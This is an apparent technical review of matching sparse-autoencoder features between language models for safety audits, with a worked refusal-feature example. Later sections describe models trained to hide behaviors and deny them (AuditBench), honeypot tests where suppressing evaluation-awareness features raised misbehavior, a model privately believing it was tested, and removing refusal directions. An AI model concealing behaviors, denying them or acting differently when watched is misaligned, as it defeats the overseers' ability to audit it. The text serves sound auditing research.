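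The study also found that one feature can fire whenever another does without being a broader version of it. One feature fired mainly on words about time, such as "today" and "morning", but also weakly on "Republican" and "Democrat". It looked like the parent of a feature for political words when judged by activations alone. Another feature fired on 20% of all tokens, had no recognizable meaning, and looked like the parent of most others. To exclude such pairs, the researchers trained a linear probe to detect when the narrow feature fires, then required the directions of both features to be among the five closest to the probe's direction. Far more pairs passed this test in Tree SAEs than in the other designs. An auditor who tests for inclusion between two models faces the same risk of false parents and would have to train the probe in each model separately.

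A tree also allows each feature only one parent, so "blue square" can't be under both "blue" and "square". When Bussmann and colleagues drew trees from ordinary dictionaries, many narrow features had several possible parents, and the researchers kept only the most similar parent for each. Depth in a tree is no more comparable between models than level in a nested dictionary, because adding an intermediate feature in one model moves everything below it down a level. Searching every level of the other dictionary for a feature's counterpart is safer than comparing levels with the same number.

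### When a split is worth its cost

Instead of using the same width for both models, an auditor could choose each width by the same rule. Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, propose description length. They treat a dictionary as a code for sending a model's activations to someone else, and prefer the dictionary that needs the fewest bits for a given accuracy. If $L_0$ features are active out of *D*, and each strength takes *B* bits, a message about one token needs at most about

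$$L_0\,(B+\log_2 D)$$

bits. The logarithm is the cost of specifying which feature is active. A typical GPT-2 dictionary with 25,000 features, 65 of them active, needs about 1,405 bits at 7 bits per strength. Sending the 768 activations directly would take 5,376. At the other extreme, a dictionary could have one feature for every possible text of 128 tokens. Only one feature would be active at a time, but the formula gives about 2,000 bits just to identify it. (Ayonrinde and colleagues give 13,993 bits for this case, which is the product of the two terms in the brackets instead of their sum.) Sparsity alone would favor this useless dictionary, while description length rules it out.

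Their toy example has two properties, A and B, that are each either present or absent. A dictionary can have one feature for each property and use both when the properties occur together. Or it can add a third feature for "A and B" and use the other two only when one property occurs alone. As with "blue square", both versions reconstruct the activations perfectly, but a sparsity penalty always favors the joint feature.

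Description length favors it only if A and B occur together often enough. A feature that fires with probability *p* costs, on average,

$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

bits per input. If A and B each occur in 10% of inputs, the costs are:

| Inputs with both A and B | Two features | Three features |
|---|---|---|
| 1% (independent) | 0.938 bits | 0.954 bits |
| 2.5% | 0.938 bits | 0.937 bits |
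| 8% | 0.938 bits | 0.685 bits |

The benefit of the third feature outweighs the drawback of adding an entry to the dictionary only when at least about 2.5% of inputs contain both properties.

Under this rule, whether to split a base64 feature depends on how the model represents base64. If the model has only one direction for all base64, splitting the feature into parts that cover 50%, 30% and 20% of base64 tokens would add about 1.5 bits per base64 token without improving the reconstruction, so the feature should not be split. If the model has a different direction for each kind of base64, a single feature may leave so much error that the split is worth the extra bits.

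The rule still allows some artificial combinations. In the example of three colors and three shapes, six separate features take 5.5 bits per input and nine joint features take only 4.5, although color and shape are independent. The separate features need more bits because the formula encodes each one on its own and ignores that a shape has only one color. The formula also leaves out the bits needed to send the dictionary, which become negligible with enough data. A code that follows a hierarchy can do better than separate features. It first encodes whether there is an animal, and encodes whether that animal is a bird only if there is one. If 10% of inputs contain animals and 2% contain birds, this takes 0.541 bits, compared with 0.544 for separate features for birds and other animals. The difference is small here, but a sparsity penalty would never favor the hierarchy.

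Ayonrinde and colleagues tested the rule on images of handwritten digits, using dictionaries with the same reconstruction error. The dictionary with the shortest description had features for pen strokes that many digits share. Narrower dictionaries had features for small fragments, and wider ones had features that resembled whole digits. The result is encouraging, but strokes are an unusually clear middle level of detail, and language may not have one.

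To compare two models, an auditor would set one error tolerance, train several dictionaries for each model, and keep the one that gives the shortest description within that tolerance. The two dictionaries could then justifiably differ in width. But the tolerance affects granularity, because a stricter one requires finer features. Granularity also depends on the text. If encoded ASCII makes up one token in a million, a dictionary can fail to distinguish it and still meet the tolerance, even if the auditor needs that distinction.

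### WordNet as a scale for vision features

A human-made taxonomy can define levels of detail independently of either model. In *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models*, Olson, Hinck and colleagues (2025) used WordNet, a database that arranges concepts from general to specific, to score features of the image model DINOv2. They trained the feature dictionaries on ImageNet, whose 1,000 image classes all appear in WordNet.

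For each feature, they listed the set *C* of classes on which it fires and found *h*, the narrowest WordNet concept that includes them all. With *L*(*h*) for all the ImageNet classes under *h*, the feature's ontological coverage is

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{|C|}{|L(h)|}$$

A feature's hierarchy height is the average number of steps from the classes in *C* up to *h*. A feature that fires on orcas and grey whales, the two kinds of whale in ImageNet, has a coverage of 1 for "whale". If it also fired on one kind of warship, *h* would become a very broad concept and coverage would fall almost to zero. A feature that fires on a single class always has a coverage of 1, so Olson and colleagues consider the two measures together.

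Across all layers, 479 of 491,520 dictionary features had coverage above 0.99, compared with 6 of as many random directions and none of the model's 61,440 original units. In layer 36, 90 features fired on several classes and had coverage of exactly 1, including features for warships, woodwind instruments, and sharks and rays. The dictionaries therefore recovered some human categories far more often than random directions did. But the 479 features are only about 0.1% of the total, so very few features have an exact place in WordNet.

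An auditor could use the same scores to check whether each of two vision models has a feature with high coverage of a given WordNet concept. For example, one model might have a feature for whales, while the other has only separate features for orcas and grey whales. Heights are less comparable across different parts of WordNet. The steps from "Pembroke corgi" to "corgi" and from "corgi" to "dog" both count as one, although the second covers a much greater range of animals.

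### Finding a taxonomy's terms in a dictionary

With language models, an auditor first has to find out which features represent a term. Yang, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Are a Shared Coordinate System for Symbolic Matching*, use existing dictionaries to match terms from different ontologies. They give a language model each term with some context from its ontology, such as the statements in which it occurs, and average the feature activations over the term's tokens. They then multiply each activation by a weight for rarity:

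$$\log\frac{N}{1+n_i}$$

Here *N* is the number of terms in a reference collection and $n_i$ is the number on which feature *i* fires. Features that fire on every term get a weight of zero. The method then ranks possible matches by the cosine similarity of the weighted lists.

The score is the average of 1 divided by the rank of the correct match, so 1 means the correct match always comes first. With Gemma-2-9B, the method scored 0.886 on matching mouse anatomy to human anatomy. The model's ordinary activations scored 0.812, and the best text-only method scored 0.734. On Chinese and English terms from conference ontologies, the scores were 0.754, 0.650 and 0.230, in the same order.

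The rarity weights are essential. Without them, one feature for mathematical or programming notation, active on 99% of tokens in ordinary text, was among the five largest contributors to 99% of the correct matches examined. To check whether the result depended on a particular dictionary, Yang, Meng and colleagues tested 39 configurations that varied the layer, width, sparsity and model, using formal mathematical statements instead of ontology terms. The method beat the ordinary activations in all of them. Width still affected the score, which on one of the two tasks rose from 0.817 with about 16,000 features to 0.935 with about a million.

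The method assumes that every term has a counterpart and only ranks the candidates, so it doesn't decide whether a term has none, one or several. For a Chinese term meaning "has first name", it ranked the broader "has name" above the correct match because the same feature contributed most to both matches. Such an error could help an auditor compare granularity. If two terms share their main features in one model's dictionary but not in the other's, the second dictionary separates them more finely.

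### Training features to fit a taxonomy

Researchers can also train a dictionary to have a feature for each term. In *AlignSAE*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2025) first train a dictionary for GPT-2 in the usual way. They then train it further on labeled examples, reserving one feature for each relation in a fixed list, such as birth city or employer. Thousands of other features remain free to represent everything else.

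One experiment used six relations and questions about invented people. The correct reserved feature was the most active one in every test with familiar phrasing and in 91% of tests with new phrasing. The features also affected the model's answers. When the researchers strengthened the "university" feature on a question about someone's birth date, the model named the person's university. Such swaps produced the exact answer for the new relation about 85% of the time. A second experiment used 20 relations.

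If two models' dictionaries used the same list, their reserved features would need no matching. But Yang, Guo and colleagues acknowledge that the one-to-one mapping results from the training and doesn't necessarily reflect how the model organizes its information. Two models could therefore have identical reserved features and still represent the relations differently.

*TaxoSAE* (Guo, Yang et al., 2026) extends this approach to several levels by stacking one dictionary on top of another. In its animal taxonomy, the bottom dictionary takes GPT-2's activations as input and reserves a feature for each of 18 animals. The next one takes the bottom dictionary's reconstruction as input and has features for six classes, such as mammals and birds. The top one distinguishes vertebrates from invertebrates. Only the animals need labels. To train the middle level, the method adds up the bottom level's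 probabilities for the animals in each class (cow, antelope and bat for mammals) and uses the class with the highest sum as the correct answer.

The best test of the taxonomy uses 24 animals absent from the dictionaries' training data. The middle level identified the right class for 64% of questions about them, compared with 17% for guessing and 26% for features selected from ordinary dictionaries. A dictionary could learn an arbitrary grouping of the 18 training animals but could not extend it to new ones, so this result is evidence that GPT-2 itself represents something about these classes. On questions about vertebrates and invertebrates as such, however, the top level was right only 51% of the time, about the same as guessing.

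The bottom level had no option for "none of these", so it usually assigned a new animal to a related one from training, such as "pig" to "cow" or "tuna" to "salmon". An auditor who recorded only the strongest feature would conclude that the model treats pigs as cows. The activations were about half as strong as usual, so a cutoff could have flagged many of these cases.

Guo and colleagues tested GPT-2 and a Qwen model with half a billion parameters, using three-level taxonomies with at most 18 concepts at the bottom level. They first fine-tuned the models on the relevant facts. An auditor would need a much larger taxonomy, and no agreed taxonomy exists for most of what a language model represents.

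### Whose distinctions the comparison uses

The main objection to an external taxonomy is that it can impose distinctions that neither model makes and miss ones that both make. A person might divide base64 by what it encodes, such as images, passwords and messages, even if both models treat these alike. The same person would probably never think to separate letters from digits, a distinction that Bricken and colleagues found in a model's features without looking for it.

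Defenders of a taxonomy can reply that every comparison has to use some level of detail, and that a taxonomy at least makes that level explicit. A width of 16,384 also determines which distinctions appear, but the number doesn't show which ones. If a taxonomy has no entry for encoded ASCII, an auditor can see the omission, add the entry and repeat the comparison. Another auditor can use a different taxonomy and check whether the conclusion changes.

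This is a good answer to the objection that a taxonomy imposes distinctions, particularly if the auditor also tests concepts left out of training, as Guo and colleagues did. It is a weaker answer to the objection that a taxonomy misses distinctions, because people can't add ones they haven't thought of, and finding unexpected differences is one of the main reasons to compare models. A taxonomy is therefore better suited to checking a known list of concepts. The auditor would still have to use other methods to compare the remaining features, including the free ones in AlignSAE and TaxoSAE.

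### Merging and splitting the base64 features

Even with a suitable taxonomy, the auditor has to decide whether to merge the narrow features or split the broad one. Suppose the new model's three base64 features together fire exactly where the old model's single base64 feature does.

Merging upward means comparing the old feature with the sum of the three new ones, which again gives an activation similarity of 1. How much information this loses depends on which features the auditor merges. Bricken and colleagues found that the digit feature and the feature for other base64 characters predict nearly the same next tokens, apart from digits, so merging those two loses little. Merging the ASCII feature with them could hide a newly learned ability to recognize encoded text.

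To split downward, the auditor divides the old feature's activations into three parts, based on whether each token is labeled as letters, digits or encoded ASCII. Each part then has a similarity of 1 with its new counterpart. But the division comes from the auditor's labels, so the old model may appear to have distinctions that it lacks.

| | Merging upward | Splitting downward |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison | One old feature with the sum of three new ones | Three parts of the old feature with three new features |
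| Activation similarity | 1 | 1 for each pair |
| What the result hides | Distinctions in the new model | Their possible absence from the old model |
| If the new model had no base64 features | One loss | Three losses |

Both methods give perfect scores whether or not the old model distinguishes the three kinds of base64, so the auditor must record the original one-to-three correspondence before merging or splitting anything, then test the old model with a linear probe for encoded ASCII, as described earlier. A probe that separates digits from letters would be weak evidence, since almost any model's activations contain information about the current token.

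## What an auditor can conclude from an unmatched feature

A feature with no partner is a fact about two dictionaries and the rule used to compare them. To conclude that the new model has something the old one lacks, an auditor has to accept four premises:

1. The search would have found a counterpart if the old dictionary had one.
2. The old dictionary would have had one if the old model represented the concept at that layer.
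3. A model that does not represent a concept there lacks the concept.
4. The new feature affects what the new model does.

### How well the premises hold

One-to-one searches regularly miss counterparts that consist of several features, as with base64. Matching groups of features, with a baseline for chance matches, fixes most of this problem. But no search can find what the old dictionary leaves out. In the Pythia experiment, 58% of the features in one dictionary had no match even in a second dictionary of the same model.

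A single unmatched feature is very weak evidence of a real difference when features that represent something both models have often go unmatched too. Suppose a new model's dictionary has 10,000 features, of which 100 represent something the old model lacks, and 58% of the others also go unmatched. The auditor then has 5,842 unmatched features, of which only 1.7% are real differences. If controls for seed, width and grouping reduce the 58% to 5% and keep all the real differences, the list shrinks to 595 features, of which 17% are real differences.

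The third premise is doubtful even when the absence is well established. The old model may represent the concept at another layer, or in a form a dictionary doesn't capture. This is why Jiralerspong and Bricken limit their claims to representations.

The fourth premise often fails too. Jiralerspong and Bricken report that most of the features their crosscoder attributed to one model did not correspond to a meaningful difference in behavior. Some were easy to interpret, such as one for the Falun Gong religious movement in Qwen and one for Native American conflicts in Llama, but strengthening them had no consistent effect. They suspect that such features are narrower aspects of broader ones that do influence the model. If so, an auditor who lists each narrow feature as a separate finding counts one difference several times.

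### False differences and false sameness

An auditor can wrongly conclude that two models differ when they share a concept but their dictionaries divide it into different features. The auditor can also miss a narrow new behavior and conclude that the models are the same because a broader feature matches.

An auditor can wrongly conclude that two models are the same even when every feature has a perfect match, because matched features can fire on different tokens. *Feature Drift* (Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues, 2026) trained dictionaries on six base models and applied them unchanged to the chat versions. The share of variance left unexplained rose by about 5% when the input changed from ordinary text to conversations, and by another 2–3% when the model changed from base to chat, so the base models' features still described the chat models fairly well. But on tokens where the two models'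 activations differed substantially, only 10–50% of the features active in either model were active in both. Fine-tuning had changed when features fire more than it had changed which features exist.

In a study of refusal, Galichin and colleagues looked for features in Gemma-2-2B that fire more on harmful requests than on harmless ones. They selected the top 64 in the chat model and the top 64 in the base model, and only five features were on both lists. They then combined each set into a single direction that approximated the chat model's known refusal direction. Removing the direction built from the chat model's list cut the share of safe responses to harmful requests from 100% to about 10%, while removing the one built from the base model's list cut it only to about 70%.

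The chat model thus refuses harmful requests with features that the base model already had but used elsewhere. An auditor who looked only for unmatched features would find none and miss one of the most important differences between the two models. The causal evidence covers one behavior in one small model, and even the better of the two directions had a cosine similarity of only 0.51 with the refusal direction. Still, it shows that matching every feature doesn't establish that two models behave alike.

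### Which error costs more

Jiralerspong and Bricken prefer false alarms to missed features, which makes sense as long as someone tests the flagged features. A flagged feature is worth checking if the probability that it is real, multiplied by the harm of missing it, exceeds the burden of the check. If that probability is 1.7%, the harm must be at least 58 times the burden. The harm of missing a hidden tendency to sabotage code easily exceeds that threshold, unlike the harm of missing a preference for bullet points.

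When an auditor can't check every unmatched feature, it can be better to remove false alarms first, even if some real differences are lost too. For example, an auditor who checks 200 features drawn at random from the list of 5,842 will find three or four real differences, and would find more by filtering the list first. False differences also do more harm when someone acts on them without further tests, for example by delaying a release or accusing a developer of planting a political loyalty.

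Wrongly reporting a difference is most dangerous when the new model seems to have lost something harmful. Suppose a developer trains a model to stop helping with malware, and the auditor reports that its malware feature has disappeared. If the feature has instead split into five parts, each too dissimilar from the original to pass the cutoff for a match, the auditor has declared a risk removed when it is still there. For safeguards, a false match is the worse error, because a refusal feature can still match its old version after it has stopped covering one kind of request. A single cutoff for the whole audit therefore can't suit both cases.

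### A procedure for checking unmatched features

Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues wrote in *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* that no established criteria existed for evaluating model diffing. The procedure below combines controls from the studies already described and is not a published standard.

1. **Fix the inputs.** Choose the texts before looking at any features. Include the behaviors of concern and harmless texts on the same subjects, and hold some texts back.
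2. **Measure the gap within each model.** Train several dictionaries per model, with different seeds and widths, and find out which features recur.
3. **Match groups in both directions.** Look for small groups of old features that reproduce each new one, and small groups of new features that reproduce each old one.
4. **Report the relation found.** State whether it is equivalence, inclusion, overlap or disjointness, and give both shares instead of one similarity score.
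5. **Intervene on the whole group.** Remove the matched groups from their models and compare the effects, using random features of equal strength as a control.
6. **Check behavior.** Put new questions to both models with no intervention.

The first four steps test whether the search and the dictionaries alone could have produced the mismatch. The last two test whether the difference affects behavior. None of them shows that the old model lacks the concept. Testing that would require probes at several layers, and even those might not settle it.

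The fifth step specifies the whole group because single features can have misleadingly small effects. In the refusal experiment, directions built from the chat model's features matched the effect of the true refusal direction only when they combined at least 32 features. An auditor who removed one feature at a time might have concluded that none of them contributed much to refusal.

### A worked case with refusal features

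In an invented example, a small model's dictionary has one refusal feature and a large model's has three. The auditor chooses four kinds of prompts, 1,000 of each, and records which features fire just before each model responds. The small model answers requests for advice on how to vote, while the large one refuses them.

| Feature | Weapons | Malware | Voting advice | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
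| Small model: refusal | 950 | 930 | 9 | 11 | 1,900 |
| Large model: weapons refusal | 960 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 960 |
| Large model: malware refusal | 0 | 940 | 0 | 0 | 940 |
| Large model: voting refusal | 0 | 0 | 900 | 0 | 900 |

The small model's feature shares 920 prompts with the weapons feature, 900 with the malware feature and 9 with the voting feature. Treating each feature as either on or off gives activation similarities of 0.68, 0.67 and 0.01. A simple tool with a cutoff of 0.7 would report three new features and one lost feature.

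The auditor next compares different dictionaries of each model. A second dictionary of the large model has a single feature for weapons and malware, and a wider dictionary of the small model has separate features for them. Whether weapons and malware are separated therefore depends on the dictionary. The voting feature appears in every dictionary of the large model and in none of the small model's.

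Group matching leads to the same conclusion. Together, the weapons and malware features have a similarity of 0.96 with the small model's refusal feature. Adding the voting feature lowers the similarity to 0.79.

The search in the other direction finds a misleading match. The small model has a feature for elections that fires on 980 of the voting prompts and shares 890 of them with the large model's voting feature, for a similarity of 0.95. The similarity is this high because all the election prompts in the sample ask for voting advice, so a feature for the subject and a feature for refusing such advice fire on nearly the same texts. The auditor should have included harmless questions about elections from the start, such as how officials count votes, and now adds 1,000 of them. The elections feature fires on 970 of these, including all 10 on which the voting feature fires. The similarity falls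 to 0.68. The elections feature fires on 99% of the voting feature's prompts, while the voting feature fires on only 46% of the elections feature's.

The auditor can now state that the small model's refusal feature is equivalent to the union of the large model's weapons and malware features, with shares of 96% in both directions. The voting feature is disjoint from that refusal feature and falls within the small model's elections feature.

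Interventions confirm that the small model's refusal feature matches a pair of features in the large model, and that the large model's voting feature has no match in the small one. Removing the refusal feature from the small model, or the pair from the large model, stops most of that model's refusals about weapons and malware. Removing the voting feature makes the large model give voting advice without affecting its other refusals, whereas removing the small model's elections feature has no effect on what it refuses. When the auditor asks both models for voting advice in 500 new ways, the large model refuses 440 times and the small one twice.

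The auditor can conclude that the large model refuses requests for voting advice, that the small model almost never refuses them, and that a recurring feature in the large model helps cause the refusals. The separate features for weapons and malware are not a difference between the models. The auditor cannot conclude that the small model is unable to refuse requests for voting advice. If strengthening its refusal feature makes it refuse them, the models differ in what triggers a refusal.

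A narrower dictionary for the large model would have led to the opposite error. Suppose it had one refusal feature that fired on all 2,800 of the weapons, malware and voting prompts that the three separate features cover. Its similarity with the small model's feature would be 0.79, above the cutoff, so the tool would report no difference. An auditor could still find the difference from the two shares, because the large model's feature fires on 96% of the prompts that activate the small model's, but the small model's fires on only 65% of the prompts that activate the large model's.

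### Model diffing in a pre-release audit

Anthropic has used part of this procedure on a commercial model. According to the *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card*, researchers trained a sparse autoencoder on a snapshot of the model from post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. They checked that the autoencoder worked about equally well on other snapshots, then used it to compare an early snapshot with the final model. They didn't need to match features because they used one dictionary for both. They ranked features by how much their average activation changed between the two on several sets of prompts.

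Some prompts were "honeypots", invented situations that tempt a model to misbehave. On tests of this kind, the features that rose most included ones for fake or suspicious content, fictional content and machine-generated text, and one for AI safety and the online Rationalist community. None was labeled "evaluation awareness". The researchers inferred that one human concept from several features in the dictionary, each covering part of it.

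To test the inference, Anthropic suppressed, one at a time, these features, six related ones, and four directions obtained without a dictionary. On 100 honeypot prompts, the unmodified model mentioned being tested more than 80% of the time and never misbehaved. Suppressing some of the directions raised the rate of misbehavior, to 8–9% at most. Suppressing ten random features with the same strength produced no misbehavior, so disturbing the model doesn't explain the result by itself. But the effect varied between tests, and on one about financial crimes no suppression led to misbehavior. Anthropic also couldn't rule out that some directions combined awareness of testing with ethical behavior. That would be a problem of composition, since suppressing such a direction would remove both.

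The comparison found no deception or secrecy features among those that had changed, but Anthropic cautions that this doesn't conclusively rule out deception. A dictionary trained on one snapshot might also lack a feature for a concept that the model learned later.

For separately trained models, Jiralerspong and Bricken recommend a similar order of work, which they call "screen-and-verify". They selected potentially concerning features by their descriptions, then strengthened or suppressed them and evaluated the results. They also tested how broad the features were. When they strengthened the CCP feature on prompts about other countries, Qwen still began writing about the CCP, which suggests that the feature does not represent propaganda in general. An auditor who matched the feature by the description "government propaganda" would have missed that.

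### Whether auditors need dictionaries at all

This work is worthwhile only if dictionaries find things that methods that take less effort miss, and much of the recent evidence suggests they often don't. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each to have one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as flattery or a secret geopolitical loyalty, and to deny it when asked. Half the models learned the behavior from example conversations and half from documents describing it. Claude Haiku 4.5, acting as the investigator, could chat with each model and use one extra tool, and then made ten guesses about the behavior.

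| Extra tool | Audits with a correct guess |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Text completion, with prompts from a second model | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's next message, with prompts from a second model | 53.2% |
| Supplying the start of the answer, with prompts from a second model | 51.6% |
| Adding an "honesty" direction to the activations | 22.3% |

The three best tools need no access to the model's activations. Without a second model to write varied prompts, they did no better than chatting alone. Sparse autoencoders provided little benefit on any type of model. Sheshadri and colleagues also found that tools that revealed useful evidence in separate tests sometimes didn't help the agent, because it used them too little, couldn't distinguish the evidence from noise, or failed to form a hypothesis from it.

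The sparse autoencoder tool in AuditBench listed the target model's strongest features on 50 general prompts. It did not compare two models, so an agent could not tell which features had changed in training. The tool's poor result is evidence against reading a long list of features, but an auditor can infer little from it about model diffing.

Other methods compare models directly without a dictionary. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) subtracts a base model's activations from a fine-tuned model's on the first few tokens of unrelated text, then translates the average difference into words. An agent with this information was more than twice as good at identifying the general aim of the fine-tuning as agents that could only chat with the models, and over 30 times better at identifying specific details. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using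 Model Diffing* isolates the main direction in which fine-tuning changed the weights. This method did much better than earlier ones on the AuditBench models trained on documents, but hardly helped with those trained on conversations.

These results may overstate how easy real audits are. *Narrow Finetuning* also reports that mixing ordinary text into the training data removes most of the readable traces, and warns that narrowly trained test models may be unrealistic. *Diff Mining* (2026), which compares the scores two models give to possible next tokens, describes an auditing contest with 52 hidden biases in which some teams failed after tens of hours of work. The techniques that subtract activations or weights also can't be used on separately trained models, whose features are the hardest to match.

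*Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) trains 3–25% of a model's parameters on a particular behavior, which separates models that already tend toward it from those that don't. The method distinguished seven AuditBench models from Qwen3-14B. But the auditor has to choose which behavior to train, and an unmatched feature could suggest one.

The laboratories that developed many of these dictionaries have also changed their priorities. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) describes how Google DeepMind's interpretability team moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving practical problems directly. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, the speaker, whose team spent most of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, doubted they had learned much in the first half of that year. The talk also describes a case in which a simple difference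 in activations between two prompts worked after more elaborate methods had failed.

*Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) describes a similar shift at Anthropic, from decomposing models completely to work that could help safety within 6 to 18 months. Newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, which makes their outputs less informative and access to their activations more urgent, so Lindsey does not conclude that auditors should rely on outputs. The shift weakens the case for complete dictionaries more than the case for looking inside models.

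An auditor can also read activations without a dictionary. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) trains one language model to describe an activation vector in words and another to rebuild the vector from the description. During the audit of Claude Opus 4.6, this method revealed cases where the model believed it was being tested but did not say so. On an automated auditing benchmark, agents with the tool outperformed those with baseline methods. This is probably the strongest alternative to feature dictionaries, because it can also reveal what a model leaves unsaid. If an auditor wants to find one hidden behavior, it is hard to justify training and matching 18 dictionaries before trying such methods. Dictionaries are more useful once the auditor knows where to look and wants to test whether a specific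 part of the model causes the behavior.

### Granularity in plain-language comparisons

The problem of granularity remains even when models are compared without feature dictionaries. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues compared two ways of describing how models' responses differ. In the first, a language model lists the differences between each pair of responses, an algorithm groups similar differences, and a language model summarizes each group in a sentence. In the second, a separate "reader" model with its own feature dictionary processes both sets of responses, and the features whose frequencies differ most between the sets are selected. Both methods use only the models' responses. The dictionary belongs to neither of the models being compared, so the experiment doesn't test ways of matching features between models.

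Both methods detected that the newer of two versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite used more tables. A direct count confirmed this, finding tables in 13.9% of the newer version's responses and 0.7% of the older one's. The language-model method produced the description "uses tables to present organized and structured information", while the dictionary method found more pipe and hyphen characters, which draw tables in plain text. Language models rated the abstraction of these two statements at 3.0 and 1.33 on a scale from 1 to 5. An auditor who compared the two reports line by line might count this single difference as two.

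Kempf and colleagues judge such statements by generalization, interestingness and level of abstraction. They measure generalization on new prompts with two numbers. Frequency *f* is the share of response pairs to which a statement applies, and accuracy *a* is how often it then identifies the right model. Earlier work combined the two in a single score:

$$f\,(2a-1)$$

For a Qwen model trained on risky financial advice, the statement that it gives harmful advice had an accuracy of 100% and a frequency of 3.4%, for a combined score of 0.034. The statement that its responses are shorter had an accuracy of 94.2% and a frequency of 82.6%, for a combined score of 0.73. Kempf and colleagues report accuracy and frequency separately because the combined score for brevity is more than 20 times the score for harmful advice. A broad behavior can obscure a narrow one in a list of statements, as it can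 in a transport cost.

The two methods performed about equally well overall, but neither detected that a version of Gemma 2 9B had learned to assume its user was female, because the assumption rarely showed in its answers to the 1,000 prompts. Kempf and colleagues suggest that access to the model's activations might have revealed it, and they don't consider either method ready to be used alone as a safety audit.

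Sentences are easier to relate than features because a reader can see that refusing voting advice is one way of refusing requests. But the grouping step can still make models look the same when they differ. The language-model method discards any group in which neither model accounts for at least 65% of the differences. Suppose one model refuses voting advice, the other refuses medical questions, and the sample contains equal numbers of both refusals. If the algorithm puts them all in one group about refusing requests, each model accounts for half and the method discards the group. With two narrower groups, it would have reported both differences.
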